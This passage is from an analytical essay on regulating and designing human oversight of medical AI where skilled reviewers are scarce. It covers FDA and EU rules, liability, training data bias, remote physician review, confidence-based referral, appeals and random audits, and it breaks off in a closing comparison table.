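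Even an expert would find this hard. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before outside tests showed how many cases it missed. A nurse who read that a model came from three American health systems might suspect it would do worse in a rural clinic, but could not tell how much worse. The FDA's list includes the sites where developers collected their data, but not the staff and equipment there, which can determine whether strong chemotherapy is safe.

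In one of the FDA's examples, the software's intended user has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the FDA reasonably considers automation bias more likely when people are in a hurry. But time and training are not always enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice had both, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

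The exemption depends on what the developer intends, regardless of who is on duty. The FDA regulates devices rather than medical practice, so a clinic does not break the FDA's rule if its only health worker lacks the training to review the advice. That worker will probably sign off on recommendations they can't assess.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which needs no reviewer, only after a clinical trial. But a tool that depends on a skilled reviewer can reach a clinic without any FDA review, because the reviewer is there to catch its mistakes. A clinic with no skilled reviewer may therefore be safer with the autonomous tool, since the FDA has at least seen evidence that it works.

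Software that advises patients or their caregivers counts as a device, so a developer who leaves out the professional loses the exemption. The rule doesn't cover software that is designed for a professional reviewer but used in a clinic that can't hire one.

The 2026 revision widened the exemption. The FDA now more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the right antibiotic can also depend on what the clinic stocks and which drugs the local bacteria resist. A tired health worker is also likely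 to approve a single answer more readily than they would choose from a list.

According to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner's stated aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The revision kept the limit on urgent decisions, but Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't made clear which decisions count as urgent.

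### Europe's competent overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interpret the output and disregard, override or reverse it. The hospital or clinic using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

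A clinic can't meet the requirement for competent oversight by having a receptionist approve the tool's outputs. If it has nobody competent, it can't legally use the tool. But Article 26 doesn't define competence, so a trained nurse might qualify to oversee a narrow tool. It also lets clinics organise their own resources, which presumably allows a specialist to oversee the system remotely.

Clinics must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. A clinic whose staff can't recognise errors will rarely have such a reason, so this duty does little to protect the patients most at risk from those errors.

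None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postponed the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

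| High-risk AI | Original start date | Start date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the wording on competent overseers did not change. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a related duty to reduce the burden on smaller organisations. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures that support such learning. A small clinic may welcome the lighter duty, but its reviewer could end up less prepared.

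The requirement for a competent overseer could be dropped before it applies to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of medical device law that would exempt medical AI from the high-risk requirements. The Commission could restore some of them later but had proposed no act to do so, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar plan in the European Parliament, arguing that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations.

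Omnibus negotiators rejected that plan in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, but the reform of device law continues. The Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, as reported in Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a financial interest in such testing, but the warning is reasonable.

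### What WHO, UNESCO and India expect

WHO's ethical principles for AI in health include protecting human autonomy, which means keeping people in control of medical decisions. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write in their BMJ analysis *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that WHO, the FDA and the EU all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. For tuberculosis, WHO instead judged particular products on the evidence. This is better than applying a general principle, but it works only where studies exist.

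UNESCO's non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) states that people should make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment, and that nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI. It doesn't specify how skilled these people must be, so almost any clinic could comply by having whoever is present sign off. But UNESCO also counts public oversight as human oversight, which gives governments another option.

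India has a stricter rule for remote care. Its *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020) forbid AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may assist a registered doctor, but the doctor must give the patient the final advice or prescription directly.

This rule could be very hard to follow in the parts of rural India where one doctor serves 30,000 people. If each person needed one prescription a year, a doctor working 250 days would have to issue 120 a day, or one every four minutes for eight hours. Many patients would go without, or the doctor would approve the AI's suggestions almost unread. Still, the rule stops companies from selling a chatbot's prescriptions to people who have no way to judge them.

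### Should the state do the overseeing?

In a South African review, *Human in the loop requirement and AI healthcare applications in low-resource settings*, Kabata and Thaldar (2024) argue that poor regions need a different kind of rule. They examined what other scholars think the human reviewer is for, who the reviewer should be and what that person needs. They concluded that the reviewer should be a medical expert with enough information and time to disagree with the software. But clinics in low-resource settings often use AI because they have no such expert. For example, health workers in rural Nigeria have used an app called Ubenwa to detect birth asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in newborns. Kabata and Thaldar therefore consider the requirement impractical there.

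Kabata and Thaldar recommend basing regulation on the human right to science, which is everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. Governments would have to make useful medical AI available, and certify and regulate it before use. Responsibility for oversight would move from the health worker to the state. The right to health requires care to be both safe and accessible, and they argue that a strict requirement for expert review sacrifices access.

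This is a strong argument against a rule that leaves a village with neither a doctor nor the software. But a national certificate can't prevent errors that depend on the clinic, such as a badly chosen threshold for the tuberculosis software. A regulator would also have to require local testing, repeated after software updates. Countries that are short of doctors may well be short of people who can do this testing.

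The evidence behind the review is also limited. Kabata and Thaldar searched only for free articles in English from 2019 to 2024, collected no data from clinics, and used a method that depends a good deal on their own judgement. It is too strong to call every kind of human review "impractical", because the health workers in Kano, who had no expert training, were still fairly good at judging advice about drugs.

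Kabata and Thaldar cite China as a country that promotes medical AI to improve access in rural areas. But China's 2022 rules for online care forbid AI software from replacing physicians or writing prescriptions automatically.

### Who pays for a mistake?

A rule about review also affects who is responsible when the review fails. American malpractice law holds physicians to the standard of care, which is the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would give. Whether they met this standard generally matters more than what the AI recommended. The table shows the likely result when a treatment injures a patient.

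| The AI recommends | The physician | Is the physician likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The standard treatment | follows the advice | No |
| The standard treatment | overrides it and gives an unusual treatment | Yes |
| An unusual treatment | follows the advice | Yes |
| An unusual treatment | overrides it and gives the standard treatment | No |

Physicians therefore have a legal reason to follow the AI when it confirms what they would have done anyway, and to ignore it when it suggests something better than usual care. This may change as AI becomes a normal part of care, but no American court had ruled directly on this by 2024. The public may already be more lenient. When Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 people to judge such cases as potential jurors, they mostly thought that a physician who followed the AI's unusual advice should not be liable, even though the patient was injured.

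When software has contextual bias, its dangerous recommendation may be the standard treatment. A rural doctor who follows its advice to give strong chemotherapy can argue that good doctors everywhere give it. A doctor who chooses a milder treatment because the hospital has no oncology nurses may have to justify that choice. Agreeing with the software is much less trouble, even though the doctor who disagrees should have a good defence, since courts usually consider what resources were available and some American states give weight to local practice.

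Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the same imbalance in a well-equipped clinic. An endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's judgement could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they must document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for delaying cancer treatment if the AI turns out to be right. These burdens and the risk of liability give even a doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong a reason to accept its judgement.

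The physician's presence can also protect the developer. American courts have mostly been reluctant to hold developers liable for faulty health software, apparently because the software only makes recommendations and a physician decides. By contrast, no physician reviews the images that IDx-DR analyzes, and the company behind it carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. A rural clinic would be better off with that arrangement than with a tool that leaves its nurse responsible. In the EU, a 2024 directive treats software as a product, which should make it easier for injured patients to claim against developers.

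### Making hospitals liable

Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, partly because of contextual bias. Because the same software can work well in one place and badly in another, ordinary liability rules give nobody a strong enough incentive to check how it performs locally. If the developer keeps secret the information a hospital needs to adapt and monitor the software, Price and Cohen would make the developer liable instead.

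This makes good sense for a large hospital, which chooses its software and can compare its output with what happened to patients, then change the settings or stop using it. An individual doctor usually can't do any of this. The threat of liability would also give developers a reason to disclose more.

A small rural clinic may be unable to use the information even if the developer discloses everything. Suppose it screens 1,000 people a year, 20 of whom have the disease, with software that should catch 90 per cent of cases but catches only 80 per cent at this clinic. The clinic misses four patients a year instead of two. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, it would need to see about 85 patients with the disease, which would take more than four years. It would also have to find out which of the people the software cleared were sick. Throughout those years the clinic would be liable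 for any negligence, because the developer had disclosed everything.

Liability could also discourage the clinic from using software that would help its patients. Without screening, probably none of the untreated people in the invented village can sue. If the clinic introduces the software, most of them get treatment, but some of the 110 people the software misclassifies might have a claim. A clinic that considered only its legal risk would refuse the software, even though its patients would be much better off with it.

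The proposal works better if the liable institution is larger than a single clinic. Sixteen clinics of that size, about as many as Penda runs in Kenya, would see 85 patients with the disease in a little over three months. A company or a health ministry could also spread the cost of claims across many clinics. But liability still encourages safety only if injured patients can realistically sue, and a farmer in Punjab who couldn't leave the harvest for an eye appointment is unlikely to spend years in court.

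### The critics of 2026

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Busy clinicians have to care for their patients and also catch errors in complicated software, which makes them the final guarantors of a product they didn't build. Malpractice rules support this argument, because the physician can be liable for following bad advice, while the developer can point out that the physician made the decision.

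They also note that regulation covers some kinds of AI much better than others. Diagnostic software in radiology is regulated as a medical device, but risk scores in emergency departments are often homemade and unregulated, and the generative AI in primary care is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has reviewed. A health worker in a remote clinic is probably more likely to have a general chatbot on a phone than a radiology system, so the rules may have little effect on the tool they use.

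Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review "symbolic reassurance" in their Viewpoint, and they see lack of time as only part of the problem. AI can spread existing inequalities much more widely than any one doctor could. A single reviewer may also miss harms to people who face several disadvantages at once, such as poor women from an ethnic minority. Abulibdeh and colleagues consider it "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" to rely on a person always being available in many poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous numbers of patients.

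The claim that review could increase the risk is plausible. A weak reviewer can make a good system less accurate, and managers may take a signature as proof that somebody has checked the output when nobody has. But nobody has measured how often either happens in poor clinics.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. One is "co-reasoning", in which the AI is one of several participants in a discussion about the patient. The American trial in which GPT-4 listed its disagreements with the physician gives this some support, but a health worker working alone has no colleagues to include.

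They also want communities to govern these systems, with the power to suspend harmful ones. This needs no specialist on site, and villagers would soon notice if the software kept sending healthy people to a distant hospital. They would be much less likely to notice the patients it wrongly cleared, so a community board would need somebody to collect and explain figures on missed cases.

The remaining remedy is to hold the organisations that design and use AI liable instead of individual clinicians. This is fairer to a nurse who had no say in buying the software. It is close to Price and Cohen's proposal and has similar difficulties in a small clinic, although the clinic would be less exposed because designers would also be liable.

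### The case for keeping the requirement

Having a person involved gives patients somebody to question and complain to, which matters when they can't find out how the software works. But that is no reason to hold this person legally responsible for the software's errors. A nurse could explain the result and record complaints while the health ministry or the developer remained liable.

Patients may also be more willing to accept AI when a doctor is involved, according to some of the work Kabata and Thaldar reviewed. This helps if it persuades people to accept treatment they need. But if the doctor approves everything without reading it, patients are trusting a check that never takes place, and when they find out, they may distrust good software too.

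The best reason to keep the requirement is that it slows premature deployment. If a country simply dropped it, companies could sell unproven software first in the places with the fewest doctors and the weakest regulators. The requirement makes developers either pay for doctors or produce evidence that the system is safe without them. The doctors' reviews can provide some of that evidence, as they did for Doctronic's AI in Utah.

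Waiting for a human reviewer can also make patients less likely to follow up. In the Rwandan eye-screening trial, those who had to wait for a human grader were less likely to go to their referral appointment. Human review is still a sensible default, even though policymakers often adopt it because of the MABA-MABA trap, but regulators should be able to waive it for a particular task once there is good evidence from similar clinics. WHO did something like this for tuberculosis. A waiver would be much harder to justify for a chatbot that gives treatment advice on any disease.

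## What could make these systems safer where reviewers are scarce?

Regulators can waive human review based on evidence from similar clinics only if somebody gathers that evidence, and developers have little reason to work in poor clinics. One remedy is to develop software that makes fewer contextual errors. Another is to design oversight that doesn't need an expert on site. Better software would be preferable because there would be fewer errors to catch, but it will take years, and clinics are using these tools now.

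### Why developers train on the same few hospitals

The main reason is that leading hospitals have the data. Although nearly all American hospitals kept electronic records by 2017, a developer who wants to know how patients fared over ten years needs records that go back that far. As Price explained in 2019, a hospital also needs staff to make sure that doctors enter the right data in the right format, and to check it for mistakes. American privacy law adds to the work, because a hospital that wants to use records for research must generally get each patient's authorization or remove identifying details, and removing them makes it hard to link data about the same person. Unlike a large teaching hospital, a rural practice usually can't pay people to do all this.

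Developers would have reasons to prefer a famous hospital's data even if every clinic had good records. IBM advertised that physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained Watson for Oncology. When Price wrote, the FDA had no explicit rule about where training data should come from, but a cautious developer would expect fewer questions about data from the best hospitals. If an injured patient sued, the developer could point out in its defense that the software had learned from excellent doctors. If most developers used such data, one who used a village clinic's records might look careless. Insurers deciding whether to pay for the software may also treat the hospital's name as a sign of quality.

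Price therefore warns that fixing only one of these problems may change nothing. A government could pay for perfect records in every rural clinic, and developers might still train their systems in Boston for the reputation and the legal comfort. This is a plausible but untested guess about incentives. One industry insider told Price that available data were a "need to have" and an easier FDA review only a "nice to have", which suggests that better data would help more than any other single change. Google's use of images from Indian eye hospitals also shows that a developer will train elsewhere when the data are good and the market is large.

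### Would a label help?

The cheapest remedy is a label that states where the developer trained the tool and on whom. Price thinks a label would not be an adequate remedy for three reasons, and the most serious concerns what would happen if it worked as intended.

A useful label is hard to write because it would have to tell a clinic how much worse the tool will perform there, and nobody knows enough about which differences matter. Developers often leave out even simple facts. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter with results by age.

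Doctors also often use products outside their labels. In one American study, 99 per cent of stent implantations in children were off-label. This can be reasonable, because a child may need a stent when nobody has tested one for children. A clinic with no ophthalmologist would be in a similar position with retinal software.

If clinics did follow the label, a tool labelled "for use in teaching hospitals" would be used only there. Price compares this to fixing biased policing by keeping the police out of minority neighbourhoods. A developer could enforce the limit in software, such as by making a tool trained on adults refuse to assess a child. That would prevent some harm, but the child would still go without an assessment.

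If buyers took a label seriously, it could help indirectly by giving developers a reason to test in more places and earn a broader label. But this works only if developers find it worthwhile to sell to poor clinics.

### Paying for better data

Price would rather have governments pay for data from the places that developers neglect. Governments could fund computers and data staff in community clinics, set common standards for records, and build large datasets that any developer can use. The leading American example is All of Us, a National Institutes of Health programme that aims to gather health records and genetic sequences from more than a million people. Its planners wanted half of these participants to come from groups that research has traditionally underrepresented, or three-quarters if the count also includes poor and rural people.

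A collection like this should help with differences between patients. It would help less with differences between hospitals unless it also recorded the resources each hospital had. In the invented chemotherapy example, software would need data on specialist nurses, treatments and deaths to learn that the strong regimen is dangerous without those nurses, and a million genomes would not include that data.

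One objection to investing in data is that a clinic short of drugs should spend its money on drugs. Price partly concedes this, claiming only that the investment would benefit later patients in these clinics, not that it is the best use of scarce money. Developers could instead give a clinic a records system in exchange for its data. This might suit both sides, but a clinic that badly needs the system is in a poor position to bargain over its patients' privacy.

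Producing better data also takes some expert time, because software trained on the decisions of unskilled staff will learn their mistakes. But specialists can label one set of images for all the clinics that later use the software, which is far less work than reviewing each new patient.

### Proof before approval

Price's other main proposal is that the FDA require developers to show that a tool works outside the kind of hospital where they trained it, including in the low-resource settings where people are likely to use it. This has a partial precedent in American law, which since 1993 has required clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minorities.

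This would weaken several of the incentives. Insurers often follow the FDA's lead, so proof from many settings could replace a famous hospital's name as the sign of quality. Devices that pass the FDA's most demanding review are also largely protected from injury claims under state law. Most developers of medical AI have used easier routes that don't clearly provide this protection, so the legal benefit may be small.

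The requirement would be expensive at first. Poor clinics often lack the records needed to test a system on past patients, so developers might have to run new trials. Some developers would probably seek approval only for teaching hospitals, which would have the same result as a restrictive label. The FDA also has no authority over a clinic in Kano, although other countries' regulators may borrow its standards.

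Requiring a tool to give equally good results everywhere could make it worse. Its developer might stop it from ever suggesting a PET scan or a difficult operation because some hospitals can't provide them, and patients at hospitals that do provide them would lose out. The developer should instead have to show that the advice suits each setting, although this is harder to test than whether the advice is the same everywhere.

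Evidence that a model works can also go out of date. Models that predict sepsis became much less accurate in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital. Price also cites a finding that 43 per cent of recalls of AI devices came within a year of clearance. The FDA now lets developers file a plan for changes they expect to make, such as extending a skin-lesion tool to more smartphone cameras after testing. Such a plan could let developers add cheaper cameras, which would be useful in poor clinics, without a new application for each one.

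### What local testing costs

A clinic could test the tool on its own patients instead of relying on results from elsewhere. Price cites a 2017 estimate that it cost $90,000 to validate one kidney model at a new American site and fit it into the staff's routine. That is more than 40 per cent of the cost of building the model from scratch, which was about $215,000.

The LLM tool in the Kenyan trial cost four cents per patient, so $90,000 would cover 2.25 million patients. The comparison is rough, since the $90,000 figure reflects American wages and a different kind of software, but testing could clearly cost a small clinic far more than the tool itself. The clinic may also have too few patients for testing to reveal much. In the earlier example, a clinic that screened 1,000 people a year needed more than four years to notice that its software was missing twice as many cases as it should.

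Sharing the cost makes more sense. Split among 16 clinics, about as many as Penda runs, $90,000 comes to roughly $5,600 each. The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry and academic group, has proposed a national network of laboratories that would test models in different settings and keep monitoring them. A health ministry could do something similar on a smaller scale by testing each tool in a few typical clinics. It would still need people who know how to run the tests, and they are scarce. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), researchers and entrepreneurs working on health AI described a shortage of local training in AI ethics and governance, and a reliance on foreign experts as a result. One said a colleague's model scored 99 per cent for accuracy but was not much use.

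Some local checks are much cheaper. For example, the Manila team set its tuberculosis threshold using X-rays it already had. Models that adapt to each clinic automatically might one day make part of this testing unnecessary, but they would need testing too.

### A doctor who reviews the case later

None of these changes removes every error, so someone still has to look for the rest. If a clinic has no specialist, the simplest solution is to have one elsewhere check the system's output. That doctor doesn't have to be available while the patient is in the clinic, which matters where the internet connection is unreliable.

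Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of this with AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients by text. AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It is not allowed to give a diagnosis or personal advice, and a second program checks each reply to enforce this. AMIE then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads everything, makes any changes, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

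In 60 invented cases played by actors, the chatbot's questions covered 64 per cent of the warning signs that examiners considered important. Among American clinicians doing the same job, recently qualified physicians covered 40 per cent, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants covered 52 per cent. The physicians reviewing the chatbot's work needed about 40 per cent less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on a complete text consultation.

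That saving lets a doctor deal with five patients in the time that three used to take, which would be very welcome in an American clinic. But Africa has about a fifteenth as many doctors per person as the OECD, so enabling each doctor to deal with two-thirds more patients would close only a little of the gap.

The review itself did not make the diagnoses better, as the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians rated the final decision favourably in only half of the cases. This result can be expected when the software is already good, because there are few errors to fix and many correct diagnoses that an edit could spoil. A physician might still catch a rare and dangerous mistake, but 60 cases are too few to tell.

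The greatest weakness of remote review is that the doctor sees only what the chatbot or the health worker wrote down. If nobody asked about a warning sign, the note will still look complete. The doctor may also not know that the clinic ran out of a drug last week. Listing the clinic's drugs, tests and staff at the top of each note would be a simple improvement, provided somebody keeps the list up to date.

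*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the hospital whose records had already supplied data for more than 500 AI studies. A hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment while a physician watched on a shared screen. The clinician responsible for the appointment, who was not always the patient's regular one, then received the transcript and saw the patient as usual.

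The watching physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. They spoke up in three cases, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. For the 98 patients who attended their appointment, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56 per cent. In about half of the cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which relied on clinicians' judgement. Some of these clinicians had read AMIE's list, so the figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy.

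Physicians who compared the treatment plans without knowing their origin rated AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they had already met the patients. Still, a model that lacks local knowledge should do worst on practicality and cost, and AMIE did, even in a rich hospital. The difference would probably be larger in a poor one.

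The study also shows that a later review can easily be missed. In 16 of 60 surveys (27 per cent), the clinician reported having no chance to read AMIE's notes before the appointment. This caused no harm in Boston, where the patient saw the clinician anyway. But if a remote doctor were the patient's only doctor and didn't read the notes, the patient would either go untreated or receive treatment approved without review.

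The Boston patients were also very different from people who lack a doctor. They had to speak mainly English, use the practice's online portal and own a computer, since a phone wasn't enough. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, and triage staff had already ruled out emergencies. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that AMIE can be used in such a practice but not that patients do better with it.

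### Passing on the uncertain cases

A doctor who reviews every case will always be a bottleneck. The system could instead handle the cases where its confidence is high and refer the rest to the doctor.

K Health, an American company, uses a version of this in online urgent care. Its chatbot asks the patient about 25 questions and recommends a diagnosis and treatment to the physician only when its confidence is high enough. In the study described in Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, its confidence was too low in 133 of the 639 visits with common complaints and complete records, or 21 per cent. Those patients already had a physician waiting for them, but in a village without one, a similar share would need to go elsewhere for care.

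India's ASHABot is closer to what a poor clinic needs. It answers questions over WhatsApp from community health workers with only a few weeks' training. When it can't answer, it sends the question to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Their answer also improves the system's knowledge base, so the midwives should gradually get fewer questions. Vedadi and colleagues describe this as graduated oversight, and its great advantage is that India already has the reviewers.

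All such systems depend on the software flagging cases it might get wrong, and contextual bias can prevent this. A model's confidence comes from its training data. If every patient with a certain pattern had the same diagnosis there, the model will give that diagnosis with high confidence whenever the pattern appears, even in a clinic where the pattern means something else. In the following invented example, a model handles 1,000 patients in each of two places and passes on the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest.

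| Invented example | Hospital where it was trained | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 800 confident answers | 24 | 160 |
| Errors among 200 uncertain answers | 60 | 80 |
| Total errors | 84 | 240 |
| Share of errors that reach a human | 71% | 33% |

In the training hospital, a human who reviews a fifth of the cases sees most of the errors. In the rural clinic, the human reviews just as many cases but sees only a third of the errors, so 160 patients get a wrong answer that nobody checks. The staff have no warning, because the system refers as many patients as before. Something similar happened in Punjab, where the retinal software accepted unreadable pictures of eyes with cataracts.

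A developer can add a separate check that flags patients who differ from those in the training data. The check is worth having because it would probably catch a cloudy lens or an unfamiliar camera. But if most of a clinic's patients differ from the training data, the system will refer most of them, and the clinic will still lack the clinicians to review them. The check also can't detect problems that the data doesn't record. For example, a patient who needs chemotherapy in a hospital without oncology nurses may look identical in the data to patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, so the software would recommend the strong regimen with high confidence.

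### Review only on appeal

In *How AI can Learn from the Law*, Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023) propose that people review an algorithm's decision only when somebody appeals, much as a higher court reviews only some of a lower court's cases. The reviewer then considers what the algorithm couldn't, such as unusual facts about the patient or a moral question. This keeps most of the speed of automation and reserves expert time for disputed cases. Their medical examples include organ allocation and fertility care.

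Appeals suit decisions like these because patients who don't get a kidney know it and have good reason to object, but a patient whom the software wrongly declares healthy has no reason to appeal. In the earlier clinic where 2 per cent of people had the disease, the test gave 98 false alarms and missed two cases. The 98 might well appeal, particularly if the alternative was a day's travel, but the two who most needed a doctor would go home believing they were healthy.

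The court analogy also holds only if people know how to appeal and can afford to. Health workers could appeal for patients, and a nurse who thinks a child looks much sicker than the software suggests should have an easy way to reach a doctor. But health workers may not appeal often, since those in Kano rarely reported the LLM's errors. An appeal would have to take less effort than those reports did and bring a quick answer.

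### Audits and monitoring

Auditors choose which cases to review, so an audit doesn't depend on the software's confidence or on a patient's complaint. In his 2025 article, Price proposed that experts spot-check AI systems or audit random samples once the systems are in use, according to The Regulatory Review.

Existing monitoring falls far short of this. American manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices to an FDA database, but clinicians and patients don't have to report anything. Price cites a study of the reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that 98 per cent of them concerned five devices and most described the problem only as a "malfunction". A database of known injuries would miss most contextual errors anyway, because people can't report a case of tuberculosis that the software missed if they don't know it was missed.

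A random audit can be small. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a sample of 59 cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. A sample of about 150 cases gives roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the error rate has doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. At five minutes each, a remote specialist could review 150 cases in less than two working days.

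Sampling could also make expert review affordable for a whole country. Checking every question from Rwanda's community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year by the earlier estimate. Checking one in a thousand would cost about $13,000 and cover about 15,000 questions, enough to compare districts or to find a subject the LLM often gets wrong.

Audits are much worse at finding rare errors. Among the 884 people whom the software cleared in the low-prevalence clinic, only two had the disease. An auditor would have to examine about 1,300 cleared people to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a missed case, which is more than the clinic clears in a year. Several clinics could pool their samples, and auditors could check more of the people who scored just below the threshold. They should still check some of the people with the lowest scores, because anyone the software wrongly cleared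 with high confidence would be among them.

An auditor who looks only at records has the same problem as the remote doctor. The auditor can tell from a record that the software misread an X-ray, but a harmful recommendation for strong chemotherapy will look correct. To find that error, somebody has to follow the patients and count the deaths. This is hard, and Penda's follow-up calls reached only about 39 per cent of patients. But of these methods, only outcome monitoring could reveal a harmful treatment recommendation that everyone involved believes is right.

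Monitoring also costs money. According to Price, American insurers rarely cover continuous monitoring, so poorer health systems may be unable to afford it and richer ones may lack the incentive. Price suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, could pay hospitals to use AI on condition that they report how well it works. The reports should include successes, so that clinics can learn better ways to use a tool from each other. Donors or health ministries that pay for the software could set the same condition.

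Somebody must also have the power to act on audit results. Finding twice the expected number of errors doesn't help if the clinic can't change the tool's settings or stop using it.

### A smaller job for the person in the room

Until such systems exist, the health worker on site will keep reviewing the output. In 2025, Price proposed a short-term measure: give that person a clear and limited role, with training and support for it. Price told Michigan Law that whoever puts a human in the loop should say what that person is there to do.

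Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a similar argument by Davy van de Sande and colleagues, who think that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene. A rural nurse could rarely meet these conditions for everything an LLM might recommend, but could meet them for a few questions, such as whether the drug is in stock, whether the patient is pregnant and whether the patient looks much sicker than the software's output suggests.

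Limiting the reasons for which a reviewer may overrule the AI can improve accuracy even if the reviewer catches no more errors. The weaker reviewer in the earlier example repaired 10 per cent of the AI's errors but overturned 5 per cent of its right answers, which lowered accuracy from 90 to 86.5 per cent. Suppose the same reviewer may object only for a few stated reasons, and as a result overturns just 0.5 per cent of the right answers while still repairing 10 per cent of the errors. Accuracy would then be 90.6 per cent, slightly higher than with no reviewer.

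In Kano, health workers judged advice about drugs much better than advice about laboratory tests. These results suggest it would be sensible to let them decide about drugs and to use a fixed protocol for tests. No trial has yet compared a limited role like this with asking health workers to review everything.

In the long term, Price wants developers to test AI as an independent tool that can work where there is little medical expertise. When developers apply for approval, the FDA would ask them to evaluate how the AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. This would correct for the fact that much of the existing evidence comes from studies where experts stood by in case something went wrong.

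People who build health AI in poorer countries may not welcome the idea. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that the 21 developers and researchers interviewed, who worked in 13 countries, saw human oversight as indispensable. One described reviewing the AI's suggestions every day. Most were grantees of a single Canadian funder, and they weren't staff in remote clinics, but they know how badly foreign models can fit local patients. Price's proposal doesn't require removing a useful reviewer. It concerns clinics without one, and developers should know what happens in such a clinic before they sell the tool there.

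The test should also use the least-trained person who is likely to operate the tool. Price notes that the developer of IDx-DR did this for its American trial by seeking out camera operators who had never used a retinal imaging system. A developer could give such people only the training a real clinic could afford, let them use the tool on every patient who comes in, and have experts examine the same patients separately. Unreadable images and abandoned attempts should count as failures, and so should correct results that the operator misunderstands, as when the Kano worker cancelled a malaria test but kept the drug.

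This kind of test would have exposed several problems in earlier trials, including how badly members of the public did with chatbots that could usually name the right condition on their own. Most AI device problems reported to the FDA are technical faults, but Price cites a finding that problems with how people used the device were four times as likely as technical faults to harm a patient.

Trials are less useful for an LLM that answers any question, because they can't cover everything a health worker might ask. A trial in ten clinics can also miss problems that appear only in other clinics, so trials reduce the need for audits but don't replace them.

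### How the designs compare

The designs miss different errors, so a clinic would do best to combine several. For example, a nurse with a short list of questions can spot a missing drug, while a remote auditor looks for misdiagnoses that the system made with high confidence. The evidence ratings below apply to clinics with few skilled staff.

| Design | Skill needed on site | Connection needed | Contextual errors it can detect | Strength of evidence |
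|---|---|---|---|---|
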